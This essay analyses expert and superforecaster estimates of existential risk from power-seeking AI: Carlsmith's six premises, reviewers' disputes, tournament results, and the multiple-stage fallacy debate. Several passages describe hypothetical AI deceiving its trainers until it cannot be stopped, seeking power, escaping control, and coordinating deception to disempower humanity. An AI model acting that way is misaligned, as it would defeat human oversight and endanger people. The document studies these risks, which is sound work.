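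Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reach similar totals, 0.5% and 0.4%, but disagree about the individual steps. Aschenbrenner gives alignment difficulty 40% and Garfinkel gives it 15%. Garfinkel gives higher probabilities to disempowerment and to catastrophe, with 75% for catastrophe against Aschenbrenner's 50%. If the first three premises were known to be true, Garfinkel would put the remaining risk at about 11% and Aschenbrenner at 6.5%. They would also want different research. Garfinkel's doubts are about how training shapes an AI's behaviour, while Aschenbrenner asked for work on whether AI capabilities could jump suddenly and whether many systems could deceive people in the same way for years.

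Timelines account for a fifth to a quarter of the gap in both pairs. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030. Aschenbrenner expected them to arrive well after other very capable AI, because he thought long-range strategic planning was much harder than skills such as human-level use of language. If so, people would have years of experience with powerful but less dangerous systems, which could help them make the dangerous ones safe. His longer timeline therefore lowers his risk estimate at premise 1 and again, less visibly, by leading him to expect the later problems to be easier.

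### Would trained systems seek power?

Garfinkel puts alignment difficulty at 15% largely because he has doubts about instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. He accepts that for the vast majority of objectives an AI could have, the best way to achieve them would involve gaining power in harmful ways, but he doubts that we can infer much from this about the systems people will train.

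His simplest example is a toy car that can leave its engine off or turn it on and then choose its speed. Turning on the engine opens up all but one of the car's possible futures, so it is the right first move for nearly any goal about where the car should end up. But if people penalise the car for turning on the engine, it will quickly learn to stay still. Adding thousands of finer speed settings makes the engine useful for even more goals without making the training harder.

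Garfinkel expects a real system to make mistakes when it generalises from its training to new situations. In another of his examples, people train an AI to avoid violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalise anything close to violence, but the training environment has only one such door. In a new building, the AI uses the fire exits but still doesn't hurt anyone. It is misaligned, since it does something its designers didn't want, but it isn't seeking power. He thinks an AI could reject murder in much the way people do, by considering it and rating it very badly whatever else it might achieve.

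Garfinkel also thinks a helpful assistant is a long way from a system that can conquer the world. For human feedback to turn one into the other, people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour, including clumsy attempts at conquest. He considers it an open question whether a useful AI that kills everyone is like a plane that crashes, which bad engineering can produce, or like trousers that explode, which it can't.

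Carlsmith answered that he worries less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that an AI produces for bad reasons. If an AI trained to do science came to want scientific knowledge above all else, it might behave well until nobody could stop it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. More training wouldn't remove that goal, because the AI would already be behaving as its trainers want. He conceded to Garfinkel that this is "a pretty specific kind of story" and that he would feel a lot better if he knew such deception would never happen.

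Garfinkel partly agreed. Overseers can see the mistakes of a system that learns by trial and error, but a system that practices in an internal simulation may develop a dangerous strategy without anyone seeing it. He found it hard to say how much danger this adds, partly because he and Carlsmith mean different things by planning. Garfinkel counts a system as planning when it uses a simulation to improve its general way of responding to situations. Carlsmith counts it as planning when it predicts the results of its actions and picks one accordingly, even if its general way of responding never changes. Garfinkel therefore doubted that planning could emerge in some simple types of neural network, while Carlsmith saw no such obstacle. This difference in definition alone could lead two people to give premise 3 very different probabilities.

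Another of Garfinkel's reasons is that he expects AI systems that take over work like building the International Space Station to be networks of specialised parts, as were the thousands of people and many separate pieces of software that built it. Any dangerous behaviour might then come from how the parts interact, and keeping people involved at key points would be a more promising safeguard. Carlsmith agreed that this would be more hopeful, but he suspects that much of the important thinking would still happen inside the individual parts, where people understand it least.

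Wallace suspected that people won't know how to make APS systems until they understand the systems' goals and motivations, and he was sceptical that anyone would teach an AI its goals through something as crude as training data. If he is right, people are unlikely to build a dangerous system that nobody understands. This view would help explain why he gave only 10% to timelines and 30% to alignment difficulty. The first anonymous reviewer also thought that further progress might require better control over how AI systems make decisions, but gave alignment difficulty 80%.

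### Thorstad's case against instrumental convergence

Thorstad's overall probability is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. On a log scale, alignment difficulty accounts for 48% of the gap and disempowerment for 35%. But he gives timelines and catastrophe slightly higher probabilities than Carlsmith does. In his review, he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. He explains what he thinks such an argument would have to establish in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026).

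Thorstad starts by arguing that many different agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help them achieve many different goals, though people often draw that conclusion. Agents care about several things at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. And an agent that does pursue power may want only a little of it. Most people seek some money and influence, but hardly any seek permanent control over humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things such as power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

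To be dangerous in the relevant way, an AI must care far too little about avoiding disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighs that concern. An AI can be misaligned by most definitions without meeting either condition, for example if it puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

Thorstad accepts that trained systems can learn the wrong goals. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He argues that such examples often depend on very simple systems and fall far short of the misalignment the argument needs. He says a system trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to misunderstand what people want. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o,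 an OpenAI model he called far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

That exchange is weak evidence. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can recognise the right thing to say, but an agent with real opportunities and a strong incentive might still act differently. A system hiding its goals would have given the same answer, and Thorstad himself lists deception among the reasons misaligned goals may be hard to detect.

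Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a simple model, most possible ways to reward an agent favour keeping its options open, which includes not being shut down. In a 2024 working paper, Thorstad objected that people don't choose rewards at random. He argued that the theorem shows that designers need to use some judgement, not what will happen when they do. In an earlier theorem, Soares, another reviewer, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen imagined a superintelligent agent dividing resources among the regions of a universe, and found that it would willingly drain any region it didn't care about. Thorstad thinks a result of this kind may be strong enough for the argument if its assumptions hold, but that the conclusion then depends on the assumptions about what the agent will trade away rather than on instrumental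 convergence.

Thorstad makes a good case that supporters haven't proved the strong claim, but his 0.1% credence in premise 3 goes further and comes close to implying that the claim is almost certainly false. Garfinkel has a very similar objection to instrumental convergence but gives the premise a probability 150 times higher. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that if the thesis is false, "things are really looking up".

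Thorstad's paper is harder to convert into probabilities because it restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims, whereas the review form asked for conditional ones. An objection to instrumental convergence counts against several of the unconditional claims at once: that safe systems will be much harder to build, that some systems will seek power, and that humanity will lose power. In Carlsmith's chain, the objection should mainly lower the probability of premise 3. The estimates for premises 4 and 5 already assume that premise 3 is true, which means that useful systems without a dangerous tendency to seek power are hard to build. Using the objection again to lower premises 4 and 5 would count the same doubt twice.

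### Could people correct the failures in time?

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for a trillion dollars of damage but gave disempowerment 20%, half Carlsmith's figure. He saw society as a collection of selfish and often dangerous agents that keep one another in check. He considered China a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet it had not taken over the world. He expected a misaligned AI to face rivals too, because it would appear in a world already full of other AI systems, some specialised in cyber defence and others built by opposing militaries to fight each other. As a last resort, he argued, governments could intercept shipments of computer chips or destroy data centres.

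Aschenbrenner thought this balance could break down in two ways. One AI might improve too quickly for anything else to keep up ("foom"). Or many systems might deceive people in the same direction for years, until they controlled everything that matters.

Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems protects people only if people can compete too. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules the world and human groups constantly hold each other back. He added that AI systems' failures could coincide without cooperation, because if nobody has worked out how to build safe APS systems, everyone who builds them will build unsafe ones.

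Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith agree that people would be in a good position if they could build safe systems as capable as the unsafe ones. They disagree about what happens otherwise. Aschenbrenner thinks that using narrower AI tools, physically controlling computing power and setting one AI against another would be enough. Carlsmith thinks most of these measures will stop working as the unsafe systems improve. He also thinks controlling computing power would be harder than it sounds, because running an AI takes far less of it than training one, so an escaped system might need only a small share of the world's supply. Levinstein, who gives disempowerment 50%, wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and about whether people might simply hand power over.

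Many of the reviewers' estimates also depend on warning shots, meaning early failures that are serious enough to make people act but not irreversible. Aschenbrenner expected a strong response to them, perhaps a halt to the development of the dangerous systems while people used safer AI to solve the problem. He argued that governments are usually too cautious about new technology, and pointed out that regulators had suspended a Covid vaccine during the pandemic over extremely rare side effects. Carlsmith gave gain-of-function research on viruses as an example of governments not being cautious enough. He also thought there might be only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could scare the whole world into stopping but couldn't yet win.

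Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, was more pessimistic about people than about the technical problem. He thought the useful range for warning shots was narrow and expected civilisation to respond badly even if it got one, so he thought humanity could fail at alignment even if it wasn't especially hard. Kokotajlo observed that much of the optimism about AI rests on, or at least accompanies, an expectation of warning shots, and that there are many ways not to get a suitable one.

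Carlsmith's chain has no separate step for warning shots, so reviewers had to decide where to count them. The first anonymous reviewer thought that warning shots and the lessons people drew from them would prevent high-impact failures, and gave 10% to premise 4 and 90% to premise 5. Aschenbrenner expected the damage to happen and people to recover from it, and gave 65% and 20%. Their estimates for premise 4 differ by a factor of 6.5, but the products of the two steps are 9% and 13%. Nanda suggested giving warning shots a separate step, which would make disagreements like this one easier to interpret.

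### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

Most of the reviewers who answered gave premise 6 at least 75%, and those who had doubts gave partly moral reasons. Tarsney, at 80%, thought it plausible that in some of these futures people should have given AI systems power but refused. Garfinkel, at 75%, similarly suggested that people might enslave AI systems or create ones that suffer, and that humanity might never give up its power on purpose, so losing it by accident could turn out better than keeping it.

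Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for his 50%. He expected people to fight hard against an obviously hostile AI and win, so he thought any AI they failed to stop would probably have goals that were only slightly wrong. It might, for example, maximise real economic output and neglect opera. He compared the most likely outcome to the victory of a political party one dislikes. He also saw no clear difference between training an AI and the crude process of evolution that gave people their morality, so he took off half for the chance that an AI would end up with values at least as good.

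Carlsmith rejected both arguments. He thinks that in most futures where the first five premises hold, people want to stop what is happening and can't. He also doubts that an economy-maximising AI would stay benign. Economic output and welfare go together today, but they might not once something far more capable than people maximised one of them. In response to the argument from evolution, he asked whether training an AI to maximise clicks on a website would give it something like human morality. If it wouldn't, and Aschenbrenner still had no preference between the AI's values and his own, Carlsmith suspected that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed about the nature of morality.

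## Superforecasters' estimates for the same six steps

Open Philanthropy chose most of its twelve reviewers for their knowledge of AI or philosophy. It also paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 to put Carlsmith's argument to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions about world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title in an earlier research tournament and the rest on Good Judgment Open, a public geopolitical forecasting website.

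### The panel's numbers

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, each working alone, filled in almost the same form as the earlier reviewers. The form had one new question, about whether splitting the argument into six premises had lowered their totals. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could work as a team and challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

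The ratios, log shares and products in the table are calculated from the estimates. A negative log share means the panel gave the step a higher probability than Carlsmith did.

| Premise | Panel, working alone (2022) | Panel, final (May 2023) | Carlsmith (2021) | Carlsmith ÷ final panel | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% | 0.8 | −6% |
| 2. Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% | 0.9 | −4% |
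| 3. Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% | 0.7 | −12% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | 65% | 2.6 | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% | 8.0 | 65% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 27% |
| Product of the six | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 25 | 100% |
| Stated total | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 5 | |

The panel's medians give a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The panel's lower figure for high-impact failures roughly cancels that difference, so the two sides nearly agree on the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 (10% for the panel, 13.5% for Carlsmith). They disagree more about whether people would then lose control for good, which Carlsmith gives a 40% chance and the panel 5%.

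Premise 6 is partly a question about values. Without it, the gap between the products shrinks from 25-fold to tenfold, and the disempowerment premise accounts for nearly nine tenths of the remaining gap.

Judging by the 2022 answers, few forecasters also seem to hold a view near the panel's 40% median on premise 6. Of the twenty who gave a clear number, nine said 95% or more and seven said 20% or less. When answers cluster at both ends like this, the median can move a long way if a few people change their minds or join the panel. That alone may explain its fall from 76.5% to 40%.

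### Why the medians don't multiply to 1%

The final medians multiply to 0.2%, but the panel's median for the total is 1%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the person who gives the median estimate at one step may not give it at another step or for the total. Suppose three forecasters consider two steps. The first says 90% and 10%, the second says 10% and 90%, and the third says 20% and 20%. The median at each step is 20%, and these medians multiply to 4%. But the three totals are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median total is 9%.

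The product of the median step estimates can be higher or lower than the median total. When the superforecasters worked alone, the product was 0.9% and the median total was 0.3%. Whether the panel's estimate rose or fell between 2022 and 2023 therefore depends on which of the two figures is used.

Some forecasters also gave totals that don't follow from their own steps. Most sets of answers from 2022 multiply to roughly the stated total, but one forecaster's multiply to 0.4% when the stated total was 15%, and another's to 0.007% when the stated total was 5%. These forecasters may have distrusted the multiplication, or counted routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. Good Judgment's public spreadsheet gives individual answers only for 2022, so readers can't tell how much of the final mismatch comes from answers like these.

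In comparisons with Carlsmith, the stated 1% better reflects the panel's view of the total risk. The product of the step estimates is useful only for seeing which steps the difference comes from.

### 80% for one kind of advanced AI and 40% for another

Good Judgment also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The panel's medians were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 2070 figure looks odd beside the panel's 80% for APS systems becoming feasible by then.

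The two figures can both be right. AGI usually means a system that can do nearly everything people can, which takes much broader abilities than an APS system needs. APS systems could also be feasible even if no one has built one. Carlsmith accepts that the figures are technically compatible but leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

Other forecasts show how much a definition can matter. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. A later survey asked the same people about AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour altogether or that transforms the economy just as profoundly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave this a 13% chance, which is lower than their first estimate even though the deadline was twenty years later.

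The wording of the questions could change even a single forecaster's answers. One member of the Good Judgment panel found two possible meanings of "strategic awareness" and answered every question twice, once for each meaning. Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers for the spreadsheet.

The panel also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. This is well above the 1% it gave for Carlsmith's six-premise argument. The 6% question covers another 130 years, includes any route that involves losing control of AGI, and assumes that AGI arrives. Its answer is at least as good a guide as the 1% to the panel's view of AI risk in general.

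### How the forecasters reached low totals

The forecasters reached low totals in very different ways. One gave 100% to alignment difficulty and 0.001% to high-impact failures. On those numbers, unsafe systems are certain to be much easier to build than safe ones but will almost never do serious damage. Another gave 100% to both of those steps but 20% to disempowerment, which implies that serious damage would occur but people would probably recover from it. A third gave only 5% to the first step, timelines. The first two forecasters differ in much the same way as the first anonymous reviewer and Aschenbrenner did over warning shots.

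Good Judgment labelled ten of the 21 superforecasters as AI experts, and they weren't uniformly more worried than the rest. The experts' median was higher than the non-experts' for alignment difficulty (65% against 40%), but lower for high-impact failures (13.5% against 40%) and premise 6 (20% against more than 95%). The two groups' estimates for disempowerment were almost identical. With only about ten people in each group, some of these differences could be due to chance, but they give little support to the idea that the panel's low totals simply reflect a lack of technical knowledge.

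An appeal to base rates would produce the panel's overall pattern. New technologies almost never lead to extinction, so the estimated chance that AI will should start low. This argument applies directly to the last steps of the chain but gives little reason to doubt that companies will build capable AI. A critic who had talked to a few superforecasters about AI reported that they mainly offered this kind of argument. The critic replied that the conclusion depends entirely on which base rate one picks, and that advanced AI is more like the arrival of a smarter species than an ordinary invention.

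Another commenter disputed that comparison, objecting that the critic was using one contested view of AI to dismiss people who didn't share it. The objection seems fair, but it also applies to the superforecasters, since treating AI as an ordinary technology is contested too. Past cases can't settle the disagreement because the two sides disagree about which cases are relevant.

### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

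Carlsmith moved his estimates a little towards the panel's. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to defer to their numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. He was even less inclined to defer on premise 6, because he thinks it is largely a matter of ethics.

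He did think the panel's lower numbers should make him at least a bit less confident in his own view, if higher numbers would have made him more confident. How much less depends on how surprising the numbers were, and he hadn't written down a prediction beforehand. He grouped the result with other outside evidence, such as the fact that markets and academic economists seem to expect explosive economic growth from AI less strongly than he does.

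Carlsmith's first reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes. People on both sides often know the same considerations but weigh them differently. He suggests that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing, which may not show up in what they write. If so, their estimates could deserve more trust than their written arguments.

The doubt about their long-range record is harder to answer. The research programme that first identified superforecasters aimed to improve intelligence analysts' probability judgements, and it had to use questions that would resolve quickly. Its best performers stayed accurate for several years, but on similarly short-term questions. Some people who work on AI risk would therefore give the panel almost no weight. They argue for deferring to people with a good record in the field itself, and say that superforecasters have repeatedly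 underestimated AI progress. The usual reply is that nobody has a record in everything the later premises involve. Predicting whether people would regain control after a disaster takes some knowledge of governments, militaries and markets as well as AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger exercise had tested whether experts and superforecasters would come to agree if they had to argue with each other. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Over four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the rules rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

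In their final estimates, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, while experts put it at 6%. The Institute's Ezra Karger discussed these figures in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Estimates differed by a similar ratio for AI catastrophes, which the tournament defined as events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median for such an event by 2100 was 2.1%, while AI specialists gave 12%.

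The two groups' failure to converge is only limited evidence that argument doesn't narrow this disagreement, because they may have argued very little. One participant said that hardly any arguing took place, at least in their group, and that most superforecasters never engaged with the case for AI risk in any depth. Another recalled the tedium of restating the same general scepticism for dozens of slightly different questions. These are only two people's recollections, but if they are typical, the groups would have stayed apart however good their arguments were. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's later, more focused attempt with 22 people.

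The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which could have pulled participants' answers towards that figure. One reader of the results suspected that the experts had stayed near this anchor while the superforecasters resisted it, but the same list could equally have raised the superforecasters' estimates.

The complaint about effort applies less to the Good Judgment panel, because its original members each reviewed Carlsmith's report before giving any numbers. Their total was still low, which makes it harder to attribute the whole disagreement to superforecasters not having seen the arguments, although reading a report alone is not the same as having someone press its strongest points.

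### What the forecasts got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages.

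| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This is a bad result for the superforecasters, but it counts as fewer than four separate failures, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was likely to get all four questions wrong.

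The experts did worse on some questions about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both these questions and the AI ones, but on AI that made their forecasts more accurate.

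Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. People who expect continuity do well on such questions, so the results provide little evidence about who would notice a real break with the past.

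The Institute also checked whether forecasters' short-range accuracy was correlated with their views about the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, a good short-range record gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates to the experts' estimates, or the reverse.

### What such checks can settle

Forecasts of AI's arrival have changed since then. In June 2025, the Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey experts and superforecasters about AI repeatedly. Its first three waves covered general progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. Across those waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

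A June 2026 update, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, these figures imply that a typical expert sees roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The Good Judgment panel's forecast didn't reach that level until 2070, although the two panels used different definitions. Superforecasters also now expect AI to matter more. Their most common answer in the first wave was that it would be the technology of the decade, and by the eighth wave it was the technology of the century.

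Superforecasters no longer look more sceptical than experts about the arrival of AGI. That is evidence about premise 1, where the Good Judgment panel's 80% was already higher than Carlsmith's estimate. Raising it to 100% would only lift the product of the panel's medians from 0.21% to 0.26%. The mistake about the speed of AI progress would have a large effect only if it carried over to the later steps. It might, because faster progress leaves people less time to respond to early failures, but that link needs a separate argument because a benchmark score doesn't establish it.

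LEAP's questions about adoption also bear somewhat on premise 2, since they show how much people want to use capable AI. The resolved tournament questions don't test whether training produces systems that seek power (premise 3) or whether people could contain them. A trillion-dollar failure would be easy to recognise, but its absence in the next few years would be only weak evidence about the decades up to 2070. If premise 5 came true, people might no longer be able to score the forecasts. No event could settle the moral part of premise 6.

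More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Others concern spending on computer research, the share of people in work or looking for it, and the size of the software industry. The answers will show how quickly AI is arriving and spreading, but Carlsmith and the panel disagree mostly about whether people could recover after AI had done serious damage.

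## Does splitting a risk into steps distort the estimate?

The Good Judgment panel put the total risk from the six-premise argument at 1%, five times the product of its median step estimates. Some critics think people who multiply many step probabilities get totals that are too low, so they would expect a gap in that direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His colleague Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, suspected that it was the main reason Carlsmith's estimate was as low as 5%.

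### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a political forecast. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. According to the Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed the first four stages by late March 2016. Prediction markets at that point gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's estimates for the two remaining stages.

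Trump's success doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Arbital allows that a low starting estimate may have been reasonable. The clearer mistake is in the estimates for the last two stages. If Trump survives four stages at 50% each, he is probably a much stronger candidate than Silver assumed, so his chances in the remaining two should be higher. Raising the combined probability of those two to 75%, and leaving the first four unchanged, triples the total from 1.6% to 4.7%.

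Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way and called it "a doomed methodology". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one forecast that became famous because it failed. His other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had estimated each step on the assumption that nothing earlier had gone wrong. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a preserved brain would be too expensive, because a society able to scan one would probably have very cheap computers. He admitted that his first version was flawed because it contained so many entries for "other" problems that these alone produced a 75% chance of failure.

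Kaufman also pointed out that businesses multiply steps all the time. To predict how many people will buy something, a company estimates how many will get through each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a company can count the customers who reach each stage, while there is no similar count of civilisations that have reached Carlsmith's premise 4, so success in business is weak evidence about how well people estimate steps without data.

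### Where the errors come from

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying step probabilities can't introduce an error by itself. Any error must come from the numbers people multiply or the routes they leave out. Three of the causes of error that Yudkowsky lists matter here.

People may not update enough on the earlier steps when estimating later ones. Silver knew about conditional probability, but Yudkowsky suspects that imagining a surprising event changes people's minds much less than seeing it happen. Soares adds that if the first few stages someone named in advance happen, that person's picture of the world was probably right, so the later stages should become much more likely. Ignoring this can reduce the estimated total more than eightfold, as the earlier example of a shared cause showed.

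Soares tested himself and found a smaller effect. His quick estimates for Carlsmith's three-step version gave 77%, and his estimates for the six-step version gave 69%. He used 85% for timelines both times, so the difference came from the later steps. Their combined probability fell from 90% to 81% when he considered them in smaller pieces. He was looking for the fallacy, and he gave two of the six steps 100%.

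People may also avoid extreme probabilities. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, and six at 80% multiply to 26%, so someone who believes 90% at each step but writes 80% to sound less arrogant roughly halves the total. Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at every step. At exactly 50%, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Soares worried that the format had produced Carlsmith's 5%.

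Carlsmith's numbers don't show this pattern. If splitting the risk into steps were pushing his answers towards 50%, his three-step total should be several times his six-step total, but the three-step total is 4.6% and the six-step total is 5.1%. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he wrote both versions and presumably wanted them to agree. Giving the two versions to different people would be a better test.

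Avoiding extreme probabilities can also make the total too high. Suppose someone's honest estimates are 95% for each of five steps and 1% for the sixth, which multiply to 0.8%. If she softens them to 85% and 10%, her total rises to 4.4%. The direction of the bias depends on whether the extreme steps are nearly certain or nearly impossible, and people who disagree about AI risk disagree about this too. Soares thinks several steps are close to certain, whereas Thorstad gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1%. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers would therefore lower Soares's total and raise Thorstad's.

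The last cause of distortion is leaving out routes to the outcome. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he didn't need to win one. For AI, Soares mentions unsafe systems that someone deploys by accident even though they don't look attractive to use. Carlsmith agreed that such cases exist but doubted that they make up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%, which still leaves most of the gap between him and Soares unexplained.

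Conversely, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that listing many alternative ways for something to happen can inflate its estimated probability. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the total is about 10%. If an analyst gives each route 5% because that still feels small, the total is about 40%.

### Carlsmith's replies

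Carlsmith knew about these objections when he published his report. Its appendix restates the argument with three premises instead of six, and in positive wording, about ways things could turn out fine, as well as negative. Soares replied that the positive versions don't help, because any one piece of good news in them is enough for survival. A reader who answers 50% at each of six steps will put survival at 63 in 64, which is the same 1.6% risk as the negative version gives. Carlsmith answered that he wrote the positive versions to address a different bias. Some people think it is virtuous to be sceptical and give a low probability to any claim they are shown, so he wanted to show them the opposite claims too.

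Carlsmith's main reply, in notes published with Soares's comments, is that some claims do require many things to happen. Suppose someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. Splitting the prediction into parts and multiplying their probabilities shows how much it requires, which leaving it whole would hide. The skill is to find the number of steps a claim really has. Carlsmith thinks the case for AI catastrophe has about three at minimum: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. A reasonable person could doubt any of these without doubting the others.

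When a common factor links several steps, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise. Silver, for example, could have asked how likely Trump was to be an unusually effective campaigner, and then estimated his chances in each case. The common factors Carlsmith suggested for AI were a sudden jump in capabilities, general incompetence in how societies respond, and whether Yudkowsky is right about things in general. But he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of making AI safe should be connected to when AI arrives or how well governments handle it. If he is right, the steps are less correlated than Soares assumes.

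In a reply that his colleague Rob Bensinger summarised, Soares accepts that some arguments consist of many necessary steps and others of many alternatives. He objects to how Carlsmith classified this argument, because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

The superforecasters' answers don't settle who is right. Good Judgment asked them whether the product of their steps differed from the total they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. Most stated totals close to their products. The two large exceptions mentioned earlier fit the fallacy, because those forecasters believed the risk was much higher than their steps implied. But a forecaster who has just multiplied six numbers may copy down the result, so a match doesn't show that the product agrees with an independent judgement. The gap between the panel's medians doesn't settle the question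 either, because it changed direction between 2022 and 2023.

### When survival needs several things to go right

Soares gives an example in which each step is a condition for survival rather than catastrophe. To survive to 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a research culture that takes safety seriously and is good at it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He didn't endorse these numbers, but used them to show what happens when moderate-looking probabilities are applied to the steps needed for survival.

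Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three conditions. For example, a careless research community could still solve an easy version of the problem, and some short timelines could end well. Soares's example leaves out these routes to survival, though he had accused Carlsmith of leaving out routes to catastrophe. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its overall chance of survival doubles to 46%.

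His example is more useful as a check on consistency. Someone who accepts both 5% for catastrophe from Carlsmith's chain and 22.5% for survival from this one has accounted for only 27.5% of the probability. At least one of the estimates must be too low, and they have to decide which steps to change. Eli Lifland, whose total was 30%, raised the related objection in his review that humanity still has to reach a state in which it is safe from AI. Carlsmith's chain counts any future that avoids catastrophe until 2070 as good, even if the danger remains.

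The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne organise their paper *AI Survival Stories* around the ways humanity could survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises is false.

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
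- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

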